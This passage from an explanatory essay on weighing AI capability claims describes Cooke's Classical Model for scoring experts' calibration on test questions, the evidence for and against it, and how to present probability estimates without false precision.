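Cost has been another obstacle. *Conducting research in individual patients* lists consent forms, identical placebos, printed diaries and statistical analysis among the expenses. For AI models, software could do most of this work, but people can still drop out. The largest trial that Samuel and colleagues found ran entirely through a mobile app and lost nearly 30% of its participants. A developer that ran such comparisons should report how many users stopped, because disappointed users may leave first.

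### Testing the experts

Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a way to weight experts by how well they answer test questions, which he calls the Classical Model. It works as follows:

1. An analyst writes a set of questions, usually 10 to 15, in the experts' field. The analyst knows the answers or soon will, but the experts don't.
2. For each question, every expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. They should think that the truth has a 5% chance of being below the low value, a 50% chance of being below the middle one, and a 95% chance of being below the high one.
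3. The analyst counts how often the truth fell into each of the four ranges that these values create. For a perfectly calibrated expert, the expected shares are 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.
4. Each expert gets one score for accuracy and another for giving narrow ranges. Their weight is the product of the two, or zero if their accuracy is below a cutoff.
5. The analyst uses these weights to combine the experts' answers to the questions that nobody can check yet.

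Test questions for people who test AI models could ask how many of 40 listed tasks a model will complete, or what it will score on a benchmark that nobody has run yet. Hemming and colleagues recommend asking about future events where possible, in the same format as the questions that matter.

The accuracy score comes from a standard statistical test. If s is the share of answers that fell into a range, p is the expected share, and N is the number of questions, the analyst calculates

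T = 2N × the sum of s × ln(s/p) over the four ranges

and finds how often a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Suppose a tester answers 20 questions and the truth falls into the four ranges 4, 6, 6 and 4 times, instead of 1, 9, 9 and 1. Then T is about 12.4 and the score is 0.006. A tester who got exactly 1, 9, 9 and 1 would score 1, so they would get more than 160 times the weight if their ranges were equally narrow. This is a severe penalty for overconfidence, and many experts would suffer it. *Expert Elicitation* reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate.

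*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) tested the method by calculating weights from 80% of the test questions and scoring the weighted combination on the rest. The weighted combination scored better than an equal weighting of all experts in 26 of 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) later raised the count to 42 of 49. The weighted combinations were slightly less accurate, with an average score of 0.43 compared with 0.54, but they gave much narrower ranges.

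Most of the improvement in single-number predictions came from asking experts for ranges. Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the experts' middle values gave errors typically 1.65 times as large as those of the weighted combinations. Combining the experts' full ranges with equal weights and taking the middle of the result removed most of that difference. Averaging the middle values gave errors 1.46 times as large as this method did. So anyone surveying testers should ask for a range instead of a single number, even if they never score the testers.

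These results come from the method's inventor and his co-authors, and other researchers have been less positive. Colson and Cooke report that two earlier analyses of the same kind of data, by Clemen and by Lin and Cheng, found no significant advantage from weighting, but argue that the procedure in those analyses was biased against it. Hemming and colleagues applied the weights to forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef and concluded that weighting helps in some cases but not all. They also note that age, experience and reputation rarely predict which expert will do best, which is a good reason to test a well-known insider instead of assuming they are right.

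Another weakness is the small number of questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration between experts would take 1,546 judgments. Related questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) estimated that 18 to 21 questions in three social science studies were worth only 11 to 13 independent ones. If the tester's 20 questions were worth only 12, their score would rise from 0.006 to about 0.06. Questions about AI would often have this problem, since one unexpectedly good model can make a tester wrong about six coding benchmarks at once.

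Keeping a record of forecasts is easier than using Cooke's full method. Respondents to METR's survey predicted that by March 2027 AI would multiply the value of their work by 2.5, and METR wants to survey the same people again. A second survey would show whether their answers are consistent, but not whether they are right, because it would also rely on self-reports. Forecasts of benchmark scores or numbers of completed tasks are much easier to check.

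### Is 82% too precise?

A strong objection to this arithmetic is that it makes guesses look like measurements. A reader who starts at 10%, ignores the quotations and gives the evaluation a ratio of 2 ends at 18% after a favorable result. A reader who starts at 50% and gives the quotations a ratio of 3 and the evaluation a ratio of 20 ends at 98% after the same result. Sensible people could choose either set of inputs and present their answer as a calculation.

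Researchers who estimate AI risks have similar difficulties. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) has experts estimate probabilities after practice exercises, while experienced forecasters question their reasoning. But according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, checking such estimates against what happens is still an unsolved problem, and different groups of experts disagree.

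Someone who calls launch quotations "some evidence" and an independent test "strong evidence" is still guessing at weights, but readers can't see them. With numbers, two people who disagree can find out whether they differ about the developer's record, the quotations or the test, and then check the evidence on that point. To avoid misleading readers, anyone who uses numbers should publish the inputs with the answer, give a range, and write "about 80%" instead of "81.9%".

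Readers who give claims a probability, instead of just calling them "promising", can also find out later whether they were overconfident. A reader who gives an 80% chance to each of 20 unrelated launch claims should expect about 16 to hold up. If only 10 do, the reader was almost certainly overconfident, because a result that low would happen less than 1% of the time if the 80% estimates were right.
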